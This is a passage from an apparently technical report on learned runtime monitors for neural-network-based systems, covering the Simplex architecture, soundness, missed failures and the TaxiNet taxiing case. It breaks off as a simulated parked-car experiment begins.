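# Runtime monitors for neural networks: how they are refined after missed failures, and what can be guaranteed about them

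## What a runtime monitor does, and what it means for one to be sound

A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations from a running system and raises an alarm when a failure is likely. The alarm may alert a human operator or hand control to a simpler backup system. Engineers have built such monitors into aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft. Many newer ones monitor systems that contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. The network, or the system built around it, is the *monitored component*.

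An older case shows the parts involved, though it had no neural network. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. An automatic ground-collision system then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue. The tutorial explains how to design mechanisms that can overrule a controller, human or software, whose safety nobody has been able to verify.

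A *specification* states precisely what the whole system must do or avoid. For the F-16, the specification is simply that it must not hit the ground. Engineers also know how an F-16 flies, so they can calculate when it must begin to pull out. With a neural network in control, the specification is often just as simple, but nobody knows in advance under which conditions the network will make mistakes.

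### Why the alarm rule has to be learned

For ordinary software, a tool can generate a monitor directly from the specification. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes tools that do this for specifications written in a formal logic. If the specification is that a failure event never occurs, the generated monitor reads the stream of events and rejects the run at the first failure event. Generating the monitor requires no data, because the specification already defines which events count as failures.

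The same derivation works for physical systems when the sensors measure the quantities the specification refers to. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance, which the designer knows.

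A car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. The laser cannot tell the two apart. A camera image contains the information, but no engineer can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from pixel values, which is why the car has a neural network. Rules about the network's internals don't solve the problem either, because, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a condition on neuron values means nothing to a safety engineer.

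Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, a tutorial on the open-source toolkit VerifAI, attribute the gap to the environment. Their example is a network that reads speed signs. Its developers trained it on labelled pictures of signs, but whether it works on the road may depend on the weather or the car's speed, which the pictures don't record. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that ordinary software can reach very high reliability because it has specifications. They think learned models are unlikely to do the same, since they have no specifications and come out of a complex training process.

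These conditions are called the *operational design domain* (ODD), a term with two definitions. Europe's aviation regulator EASA, whose wording Dario and colleagues quote, defines it as the conditions for which the designers built the component, such as certain places or times of day. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines it as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. A designer can list the conditions in EASA's sense before the first test, but someone still has to find out whether the component is safe in all of them and unsafe outside them. From here on, ODD has the second meaning, which is the relevant one for a monitor whose alarms are supposed to signal failures.

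Engineers learn the alarm rule from data. They run the system many times, usually in a simulator, and cut each run into short windows of observations. They label a window unsafe if the system violates its specification soon afterwards, then fit a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the labels from the observations. If the monitor misses a failure, they add the failed run to the data, and sometimes find from it that the monitor lacked an input it needed.

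Dario and colleagues distinguish monitoring for inputs on which a network fails from *out-of-distribution* monitoring, which uses a detector trained to flag unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector is a popular shortcut for detecting failures, but it is at best a rough substitute, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

### The Simplex architecture and the time to act

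An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it. The standard arrangement for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha developed under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program, bubble sort, but not a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not alter its items, and they give it a time limit. A small verified routine then checks in a single pass whether the output is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

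A control system has three corresponding parts. The *advanced controller*, which contains the neural network, performs well but has not been verified. The *fallback controller* is simpler and trusted. The *decision module* switches to the fallback controller when there is danger and switches back once the danger is over. A steering command can't be quickly checked for correctness the way a sorted list can, so Sha has the decision module check something weaker. It checks whether the system, after executing the command, would still be within the region that the fallback controller can stabilise, and rejects the command if not. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years by then.

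Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "would still be within the region". Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated its specification, because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A useful monitor must raise its alarm while the car can still stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. The usual switching rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by at least the furthest the system can move in one time step, and hands control to the fallback controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

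For a learned monitor, the same requirement takes the form of a *prediction horizon*, the number of steps ahead at which the monitor must predict a violation. A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If nobody brakes, the car covers those 40 metres in two seconds, so a monitor that reads its sensors ten times a second must predict the collision at least 20 steps ahead. A longer horizon adds a safety margin, but forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. Hobbs and colleagues give the same warning about monitors that simulate the recovery manoeuvre on board, since sensor noise can distort a longer simulated manoeuvre more.

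Simplex is still in use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends it for real-time systems with little computing power, but says its success depends on a switching rule that is safe without wasting the advanced controller's performance. In classic Simplex, the safety guarantee depends on verifying both the fallback controller and the decision module. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. Putting a learned monitor in the decision module, as Torfah and colleagues do for an aircraft that taxies by camera, weakens the guarantee, because even a flawless fallback controller takes over only when the monitor raises an alarm.

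### What the monitor can read, and the best it can do

A *monitored feature* is a quantity the monitor can read at run time, such as the time of day, a sensor value, or the activation of a neuron. Engineers can use the exact position of every object in a simulated scene to label runs as safe or unsafe, but the deployed monitor has only what the sensors deliver. Torfah and colleagues also advise against features that are available but unreliable. To judge whether a camera-based network is trustworthy, they prefer to use the weather and the time of day rather than the camera's own images.

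Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, turn this restriction into a definition. Their example is an autonomous plane that approaches a runway with vehicles on it and must keep a minimum distance from them. The true sequence of positions is a path π. The sequence of noisy sensor readings is a trace τ, and the monitor has only τ. For a horizon of *h* steps, the risk *r*(π) is the probability that the system violates its specification within the next *h* steps, given the path so far. A monitor is a function that assigns to each trace a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of that risk. The *ideal monitor* is the function with the smallest expected error. If error means the squared difference between estimate and true risk, the ideal monitor is

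*M\**(τ) = E[ *r*(π) | τ ],

the average risk over all the true situations that could have produced the readings, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose 100 landings produce exactly the same readings and ten of them end in a violation. The ideal monitor assigns each landing the average risk of 0.1, which can be wrong for an individual landing. An alarm threshold below 0.1 therefore produces 90 false alarms, while one above 0.1 misses all ten violations. Skurka and colleagues note that the ideal monitor can still misjudge the risk, and they require only that a *cautious* monitor's estimate never fall below the ideal monitor's. Bensalem and colleagues call the corresponding minimum error for classifiers in general the Bayes error. Engineers can reduce it by changing the data they collect, but not by choosing a different model or training method. In the landing example, that would mean monitoring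 a new feature whose value differs between the ten landings that end in a violation and the other ninety.

### Two kinds of error, and the weight of the base rate

A *missed failure*, or false negative, occurs when the system violates its specification and the monitor has not raised an alarm in time. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is an alarm raised when no violation would have followed. How serious a given number of missed failures or false alarms is depends on how common failures are.

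Take 10,000 time windows, of which 50 are unsafe. A monitor catches 48 of the 50 and raises 200 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe windows | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Safe windows | 200 | 9,750 | 9,950 |
| Total | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 2 out of 50, or 4%, and the false-alarm rate is 200 out of 9,950, or about 2%. Although both rates are low, only 48 of the 248 alarms are justified, or 19%, so an operator who responds to every alarm will find nothing wrong about four times out of five. The cause is the low base rate of unsafe windows. Safe windows outnumber them by 199 to 1, so even a 2% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are unsafe windows. If failures were ten times rarer and both error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of alarms would be justified.

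Overall accuracy is not a useful way to judge a monitor. The monitor in the table is right in 98% of windows, but one that never raises an alarm is right in 99.5%.

### Two meanings of "sound"

Researchers often say they want a *sound* monitor, but they use the word in two senses. For Aceto and colleagues, a monitor is sound if every verdict it gives is right, so a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound. They call this requirement "not negotiable" and use a separate term, *violation-complete*, for a monitor that catches every violation. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon (SEI) likewise calls a source-code checker sound if it issues no false alarms.

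Others use the word in the opposite sense. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces it to mathematical logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments, and reports that in bug detection it has come to mean finding every error of a certain class. Bertrand Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* shows how one idea led to both usages. In logic, whatever a sound system proves must be true, so the meaning of soundness in bug detection depends on which of a tool's responses is treated as the claim. If it is an alarm ("this is unsafe"), soundness means that every alarm is right, but if it is silence ("this is safe"), soundness means that every silence is right, and then no failure goes unreported.

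Torfah and colleagues call a monitor sound if it always raises an alarm when there is a failure, even if it also raises false alarms. The rest of this report uses the word the same way. The monitor in the table is not sound, because it missed failures in two of 10,000 windows.

As Meyer observes, soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting every case, just as a bank could stop all fraud by refusing all transactions. Over the 10,000 windows, a monitor that always raises the alarm misses no failures, but only 0.5% of its alarms are justified. In a Simplex architecture, it would leave the fallback controller permanently in charge, so the neural network would never be used.

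### Whether to insist on soundness

Some sound monitors fall between the one that always alarms and the ideal one, and these may be useful. In their tutorial, Torfah and colleagues nevertheless argue against requiring soundness. Full correctness is out of reach because establishing it would take an exhaustive search through everything the system and its environment can do together. Verification researchers therefore commonly settle for a sound monitor whose only errors are false alarms. Torfah and colleagues consider such monitors generally too conservative, because they raise so many alarms that people start to ignore them. The tutorial recommends accepting errors of both kinds but weighting missed failures more heavily than false alarms when training the monitor.

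The choice of monitor depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. Suppose a second monitor would catch all 50 unsafe windows in the table but raise 2,000 false alarms. Compared with the first monitor, it removes two misses and adds 1,800 false alarms, so it is better only if one missed failure is worse than 900 false alarms. That is obviously true for an airliner, but it may not be for a delivery robot that bumps into a shelf.

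Xie and colleagues similarly argue that whether soundness is good or bad in a bug-finding tool can be judged only for a particular application, where one can estimate the harm from missed errors, the computing time and the demands on the user's patience. They expect people to accept slow and irritating sound tools wherever a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Even a low miss rate may not be enough in such applications. If an advanced controller fails once in 1,000 hours, and a fallback always saves the system when the alarm comes, a monitor with a 4% miss rate allows one accident every 25,000 hours on average. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours.

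The warning about disregarded alarms also applies less to some systems than to others. Meyer reports the same experience with programmers ("false alarms kill an analyzer"), but programmers can ignore a warning, whereas a decision module that switches controllers automatically acts on every alarm. In such a system, false alarms cause lost service, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) calls reduced availability. A car that brakes hard for everything its laser detects will spare every pedestrian the laser picks up, but it will also stop for every passing van. Some operators would accept those stops in a warehouse, but hardly anyone would on a motorway.

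The evidence that a learned monitor is sound, or that its miss rate is tolerable, comes from simulated runs, recorded data and, for language models, production traffic. Mathematical proofs and statistical bounds can also support either claim, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold once the system is in use.

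## A missed failure and the feature that was missing: the aircraft taxiing case

Torfah and colleagues built their monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller converts the estimate into a steering angle. The team learned a monitor from simulated runs, but the aircraft still left the runway at one spot. They traced those failures to an input that the monitor did not have.

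### Simulating the runs

VerifAI takes a description of the environment, a simulator and a specification as input. The description is a short program in Scenic, a language for defining probability distributions over scenes. The taxiing program picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm and makes it rain in a third of the runs, always with a cloud type that can bring rain. It places the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and at an angle of up to 30 degrees. VerifAI draws scenes from the program, and the flight simulator X-Plane renders the camera images and moves the aircraft. VerifAI can spread the scenes evenly over the range, or use the results of earlier runs to concentrate on conditions where failures seem likely.

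The search varies the weather and the aircraft's position instead of individual pixels, so an engineer can understand a failed run. Learning that the aircraft leaves the runway at 3 pm under a clear sky gives the engineer something to investigate, which a list of altered pixels usually does not.

The specification required the aircraft to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the run. VerifAI also computes by how much a run passes or fails, a number called its *robustness*. If *d*(*t*) is the distance from the centreline at time *t*, the robustness under this specification is

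ρ = min over *t* ≥ 10 s of (2.5 − *d*(*t*)),

the smallest margin after the tenth second. An aircraft that strays at most 1.7 metres from the centreline after that has a robustness of 0.8, and one that drifts out to 3 metres has −0.5.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, had already simulated over 4,000 TaxiNet runs from essentially the same Scenic program, with a stricter limit of 1.5 metres. The aircraft met the specification in only 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate, all of them met the specification, so the fault lay with the network and not with the controller.

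### Turning runs into training data

To build the monitor, Torfah and colleagues recorded 500 simulations and converted them into a table of labelled windows in three stages, which they call mapping, segmentation and disambiguation.

Mapping reduces a recorded run to the quantities the monitor will have at run time. It can also compute new quantities from these, such as a running measure of how the aircraft's heading has changed.

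Segmentation cuts the run into windows of a fixed length. A window can start at any moment, so the monitor does not depend on how a run began or on events long past. To label a window, the team skipped the next 5 time steps, the prediction horizon, and checked the 10 steps after that, so a window ending at step 100 gets its label from steps 106 to 115. They labelled the window safe if the specification held in at least 8 of those 10 steps, and unsafe otherwise. This rule is meant to ignore short-term violations, and a monitor trained on such labels will learn to ignore them too. Raising an alarm for every violation would require stricter labels.

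Disambiguation resolves contradictions in the table, where windows with identical observations have different labels. This can happen because the mapping removed whatever distinguished them or because the simulator is not deterministic. One remedy is to label all identical windows unsafe if any of them is. Another is to average their robustness. Suppose three identical windows have robustness values of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. The first, more cautious rule labels all three unsafe. Averaging gives 0.5, so all three are labeled safe and the failure disappears from the training data.

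The team learned a decision tree from the finished table, which applies a series of simple tests to the inputs to reach a verdict. They biased the tree towards false alarms, as their tutorial recommends. They decided against exact learning algorithms, which reproduce every label in the table, because simulation data are too noisy.

### The shadow and the skid marks

The team's first mapper kept only quantities that stay fixed during a run: the weather, the time of day, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The resulting tree, which we call the *static monitor*, raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. These alarms were justified, because the aircraft left the runway in most simulations under those conditions. The monitor raised far fewer alarms on very cloudy afternoons.

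The cause was the aircraft's own shadow. Fremont and colleagues had noticed that TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway was brightly lit and the network did very well at noon, when the light was strongest. Comparing images, they saw that the shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they ran the same scenes with X-Plane's shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared.

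The static monitor has no input for shadows, so it uses the time of day and the cloud cover as a proxy. This works only if they predict where the shadow falls. On a runway with a different heading, the shadow would enter the camera's view at other times of day, so the monitor would raise alarms at the wrong hours.

Even with the static monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the markers that indicate 1,000 feet from the start. A long stretch of black skid marks covers the white centreline there, and the network's estimates were wrong on those images. The static monitor could not have responded to the skid marks because its inputs stay the same throughout a run, so it can only raise an alarm for the whole run or not at all.

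The second mapper added information about skid marks and used windows of 10 time steps. The new tree, the *skid-mark monitor*, raised an alarm once the aircraft had spent 10 steps on skid marks. A simple program that imitated a human pilot then took over and steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control after the aircraft left the marks. Torfah and colleagues explain that the longer window matters because the aircraft may recover from a small patch by itself.

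Fremont and colleagues originally included tyre marks among their parameters. They drew a mark on the simulated runway and varied its position and appearance, but removed it for simplicity after experiments showed it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. The two results are compatible if a long stretch of marks causes errors that a single mark doesn't. Still, this case shows the risk of discarding a feature after only one kind of test.

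Torfah and colleagues describe where the alarms occurred and show example trajectories with and without each monitor, but they do not give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for either monitor. They report that weighting the errors reduced the number of missed dangerous situations, but not by how much. The case is good evidence that a missing input caused a class of missed failures and that supplying it produced alarms in the right place, but it is not evidence that the skid-mark monitor is sound.

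### Why more data would not have helped

Suppose 100 windows from clear mornings are identical in every input of the static monitor, and in 30 of them the aircraft is about to run onto a long stretch of skid marks and will violate the specification. As with the 100 identical landings in the previous section, the monitor must treat them all alike, so it either raises 70 false alarms or misses 30 failures. Raising an alarm at random with probability *p* only mixes these two outcomes, giving 30(1 − *p*) missed failures and 70*p* false alarms on average.

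With 10,000 such windows instead of 100, about 3,000 would be unsafe. The engineers would know the proportion more precisely but would face the same choice with any type of monitor.

Suppose the monitor gets one more input, a flag that indicates whether the aircraft is on skid marks. In the best case, the flag is on in exactly the 30 unsafe windows and the monitor makes no errors. A more realistic split might look like this.

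| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skid marks | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| No skid marks | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the flag is on misses one failure and raises six false alarms. With the flag, the ideal monitor estimates the risk as 29/35 (about 0.83) on skid marks and 1/65 (about 0.015) elsewhere, instead of 0.3 for every window. The missed failure must have another cause, perhaps another feature nobody has thought of.

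### How engineers find the missing feature

In the TaxiNet studies, people found the missing features by looking at failures. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness of their runs against each parameter. The starting distance along the runway made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and the simulated images showed that the crossing obscures the centreline and edge markings. "At a runway intersection" is therefore a sensible feature for a monitor, although it wasn't one of the plotted parameters.

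*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found further candidates with a different search. It computes the set of starting positions from which TaxiNet will leave the runway and compares it with the set for an ideal system, so that the difference can be attributed to the vision network. Many of the additional failures start near the runway's edges. The camera's position on one wing also matters, because it gives a wider view of the runway when the aircraft starts to the left of the centreline. In one case, the network treated a painted runway marking as the centreline, and the study examines this error by covering the marking with a patch in the image.

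Contradictory labels are a more systematic clue that a feature is missing. If two windows agree in every monitored feature but one is safe and the other unsafe, either chance decided the outcome or some feature is missing. Disambiguation hides this clue by making the labels agree, so it helps to list the contradictions first. With finely measured inputs, exact contradictions are rare because hardly any two windows have identical values. Safe and unsafe windows then lie mixed in the same region, and a flexible learner may separate them by an accidental detail, such as the minute at which the run started.

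Researchers in program analysis have automated the step from a contradiction to a new feature. Wang, Sung and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses*, learn rules that decide whether a variable in encryption software could leak a secret key through the chip's power consumption. Programmers hide the key by combining it with a random bit *r* through the exclusive-or operation ⊕, since *r* ⊕ *key* looks random. But the protection fails if the program later combines two values that use the same random bit:

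(*r* ⊕ *key*) ⊕ (*r* ⊕ *b*) = *key* ⊕ *b*.

In their example, one variable is labeled "random" and another "possibly leaky", but the predefined features, such as the type of operation, do not distinguish them. With only those features, the learner would have to treat both variables as leaky to stay sound. The contradiction triggers a search for a new feature, which finds that the variables differ in whether the same random bit goes into both operands. The search accepts a feature only if it has positive *information gain*, meaning it reduces the uncertainty about the label. The skid-mark flag in the table above would qualify, since it reduces the uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.31.

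*Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features* (Padhi, Sharma and Millstein, 2016) had already shown that a tool can generate features on demand instead of relying on a fixed list. *Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference with Automatic Feature Synthesis* (Padhi and Millstein, 2017) describes a later tool for proving programs correct, which starts with no features and uses conflicts between good and bad program states to determine which ones to create. The method suits programs because every variable can be inspected. On a runway, a search can only combine recorded quantities, and no formula involving the time of day and cloud cover will show where the skid marks are.

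When the failures number in the thousands, software can sort them into groups first. An *error slice* is a group of similar inputs on which a network fails systematically. Domino, one of the better-known methods, groups errors using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and then retrieves a text description that matches each group. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that such descriptions come from a separate model and may have little to do with why the examined network failed.

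The alternative, CB-SLICE, works on networks that first predict a set of human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then derive the diagnosis from those concepts alone. It finds the concepts that change the diagnosis most when altered, groups the misclassified images by the network's scores for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. This links the explanation to the network's own computation, but it requires a network of this type. CB-SLICE also can't name a concept that the network doesn't predict, so if a version of TaxiNet had no concept for skid marks, CB-SLICE would have to describe the failures at 1,000 feet in other terms.

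*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose possible failure patterns. A vision-language model then looks for each pattern in particular regions of the images, and a statistical test checks whether the errors are concentrated there. A system like this might suggest skid marks even if nobody had listed them beforehand.

People can find a group of similar failures without knowing what causes them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that study participants could describe what most images in a group had in common and still be wrong about when the network fails. Different participants also drew different conclusions from the same group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) adds that a network that does badly on the discovered group often does not do badly on all the images that fit the group's description. It recommends collecting every relevant example and testing the hypothesis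 on the complete set. The shadow experiment was an even better test, because the simulator could remove the shadow without changing anything else in the scene.

Instead of looking for individual features, engineers can derive the whole set of safe operating conditions from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts writing an ODD can often state the range of each parameter but not how the parameters interact, especially where the weather is involved. Their method puts a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition that belongs to the ODD. If α₁(*x*), …, α_N(*x*) are the values of these functions at a new condition *x*, its overall score is

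α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

A condition that scores 0.5 with respect to each of two recorded points and 0 for all others gets a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD reaches the threshold, the method narrows the nearby functions until the score falls below it.

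This can reveal, for example, that low sun is acceptable on dry runways but not on wet ones. It does not identify which parameters to record, and it assumes that no recorded condition is both inside and outside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues leave it to whoever manages the data to resolve such conflicts beforehand. For TaxiNet without a skid-mark parameter, clear mornings would be recorded as both inside and outside the ODD, and an engineer who resolved this by deleting one set of records would also delete the evidence that a parameter was missing.

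### What an added feature costs

Each new feature multiplies the number of situations that the monitor has to tell apart. Torfah and colleagues count them for a coarse version of their inputs, with 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and a yes-or-no flag for skid marks:

16 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 6,144.

The four inputs other than the flag have 3,072 possible combinations. Reading the flag at one time step doubles that number, and reading it at each of 10 steps multiplies it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to more than three million. Since these four inputs are fixed during a run, 500 simulations can cover at most 500 of their 3,072 combinations. A decision tree can still be trained on so few runs because it tests only a few inputs at a time, but it then gives verdicts on many combinations that were not in those runs. A later section covers how many runs each additional feature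 requires.

The refined monitor also depends on whatever measures the new feature. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, observe that it is easy to write "cobblestone" into a list of operating conditions but may be hard to build a sensor that distinguishes cobblestone from concrete. Some conditions can be defined by simpler measurements, as light rain can by drop size and rainfall rate. Skid marks are harder to measure, because although a simulator can flag them without error, a real aircraft would need either a map, which goes out of date as tyres leave new marks, or a camera with its own image-recognition software. If that software overlooked one skid mark in ten, the monitor in the table above would miss about four failures instead of one. If the software was a neural network using the same camera as TaxiNet,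 the two might well fail on the same images.

A third drawback is that the monitor becomes harder to understand. Torfah and colleagues consider this important because a learned monitor lacks the hard guarantees of one derived from a specification, and inspecting it is one way to make up for that. An engineer who reads the condition "after noon and clear" in a tree can suspect that something other than the time of day is responsible. That is much harder with a tree that combines thirty inputs over ten time steps, even if it makes fewer errors.

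### More data, more features or a richer monitor

Torfah and colleagues name three ways to reduce a monitor's errors: simulating more runs, giving the monitor more kinds of input, and using a more expressive class of monitor. Which of these will help depends on why the monitor missed the failure.

More runs help if the inputs distinguish the failure but the training data contain too few examples of it. If only two of the 500 simulations had rain at dusk, the tree may have learned nothing about that condition, and another hundred such runs could correct that. But adding failures indiscriminately can make performance worse, as Fremont and colleagues found when they retrained TaxiNet itself. One retrained network met the specification in 82% of runs. Further training with 20% more images of the general kind raised this to 85%, but when the additional images all showed the runway intersection,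 it fell to 73%. They were retraining the network, not a monitor, but over-representing one situation in the training data can degrade any learned model.

Retraining the network is an alternative to improving the monitor, and it fixed the problem with the shadow. After retraining on a wider variety of images, TaxiNet performed about equally well at all times of day. The static monitor would then need replacing, since most of its alarms on clear afternoons would be false. A monitor was still needed after retraining, because even the best version of the network violated the specification in 14% of runs.

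A more expressive monitor helps when the inputs contain the necessary information but a small decision tree can't represent the pattern. For example, whether an aircraft will drift too far depends on the combination of its distance from the centreline and its sideways speed. A tree that compares one quantity at a time with a fixed threshold needs many branches to approximate this relationship. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) uses neural networks for this in another centreline-tracking system. The monitor forecasts *y* = |cross-track error| − 5 metres, which reaches zero when the aircraft violates its specification. It bases the forecast on recent values of *y*, the tracking network's recent outputs and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a probability distribution for *y* at each future step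 and assesses the danger from the unfavourable end of that distribution. Of the four forecasting models compared, the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations. The evaluation took over 7,500 hours of GPU time.

This monitor differs from the TaxiNet trees in both type and inputs. It uses the monitored network's own outputs, which Torfah and colleagues thought it might be better to avoid. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) give their TaxiNet monitor the camera image itself. They first compute the positions from which the aircraft will leave the runway, at three times of day and under two kinds of sky, and then train a classifier on the images the camera would record there. This classifier outperformed monitors that flagged large errors or high uncertainty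 in the network's estimates, partly because many wrong estimates never endanger the aircraft.

If the monitor takes the image as input, engineers do not have to anticipate shadows or skid marks, because both are visible in the image. But the classifier can learn to recognise only dangers that occur in its training images, which cover only six combinations of light and cloud. There is also no short rule for an engineer to inspect, and a dirty lens would affect the monitor and the network at the same time.

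## Refinement loops tested in simulation

Torfah and colleagues refined the TaxiNet monitor once, by hand. Software can automate much of this work and repeat it many times, in a procedure called *counterexample-guided refinement*. The software tests the current monitor, collects the runs on which the monitor is wrong, adds them to the training data and learns a new monitor. Each of these runs is called a *counterexample*, whether it contains a missed failure or a false alarm.

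### The loop and its ancestor

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
data = label(simulate(system))
repeat
    monitor = learn(data)
    runs    = simulate(system with monitor)
    errors  = missed failures and false alarms in runs
    data    = data + label(errors)
until errors are rare enough
return monitor
```

The first line produces ordinary training data, because there is no monitor yet. After that, the system runs with the current monitor on, and the program compares the monitor's verdicts with what happens in each run. This comparison, called *conformance testing*, supplies the counterexamples for the next round and determines when the loop stops.

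The loop derives from *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s to generate programs automatically. One component generates a program that is correct on a few examples, and a second component, the verifier, searches for an input on which the program is wrong. Suppose the task is to find a constant *c* such that *x* + *c* ≥ 2*x* for every whole number *x* from 0 to 10. Given only the example *x* = 0, the first component generates *c* = 0. The verifier returns *x* = 3, since 3 is less than 6. The first component then generates *c* = 3, and the verifier returns *x* = 10. The next candidate, *c* = 10, is correct for all eleven numbers.

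When the refinement loop stops, the engineers know only that the last batch of simulated runs contained few errors. For a car with a camera, a simulator can't prove that no counterexample is left, whereas a verifier in program synthesis often can. A later section covers how large the batch has to be.

### What the loop is meant to find

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* combines the loop with conformance testing to learn a monitor for a system's ODD, and tests it in an autonomous driving case study. "Black-box" means that the learner can run the system and record what it does, but needs no access to the network's weights or code. In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Radboud University), Cluitmans (2025) restates the definitions behind the framework and tests a variation of it.

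The definitions start from a run τ, the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs so far. A function *obs* reduces the run to what the monitor can read. With a prediction horizon of *h* steps, a sequence of observations σ belongs to the ODD if

for every run τ with *obs*(τ) = σ and every continuation τ′ of *h* steps, τ followed by τ′ satisfies the specification.

A perfect monitor in this sense raises an alarm on every sequence except these. It is sound because none of these sequences has a continuation that leads to a violation. It is also very strict. For the 100 identical landings in the first section, ten of which end in a violation, it raises 90 false alarms. Cluitmans notes that it would have to raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of the continuations ended in a violation, and thinks that in practice it might be better to let the system carry on.

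The program labels each window by what happened in one simulated run, whereas this definition considers everything that could have happened. As a result, 90 of the 100 landings are labelled safe, and a learner that minimises total errors will produce a monitor that raises no alarm on any of the 100. Weighting the errors, or using the more cautious labelling rule from the taxiing case, brings the monitor closer to the strict definition.

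### Three scenarios with a parked car

Cluitmans tested the loop on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting a parked one. A simple program with no neural network drove the car by keeping it in the middle of its lane, so the experiment is evidence about the loop but not about how well a monitor can evaluate a network.

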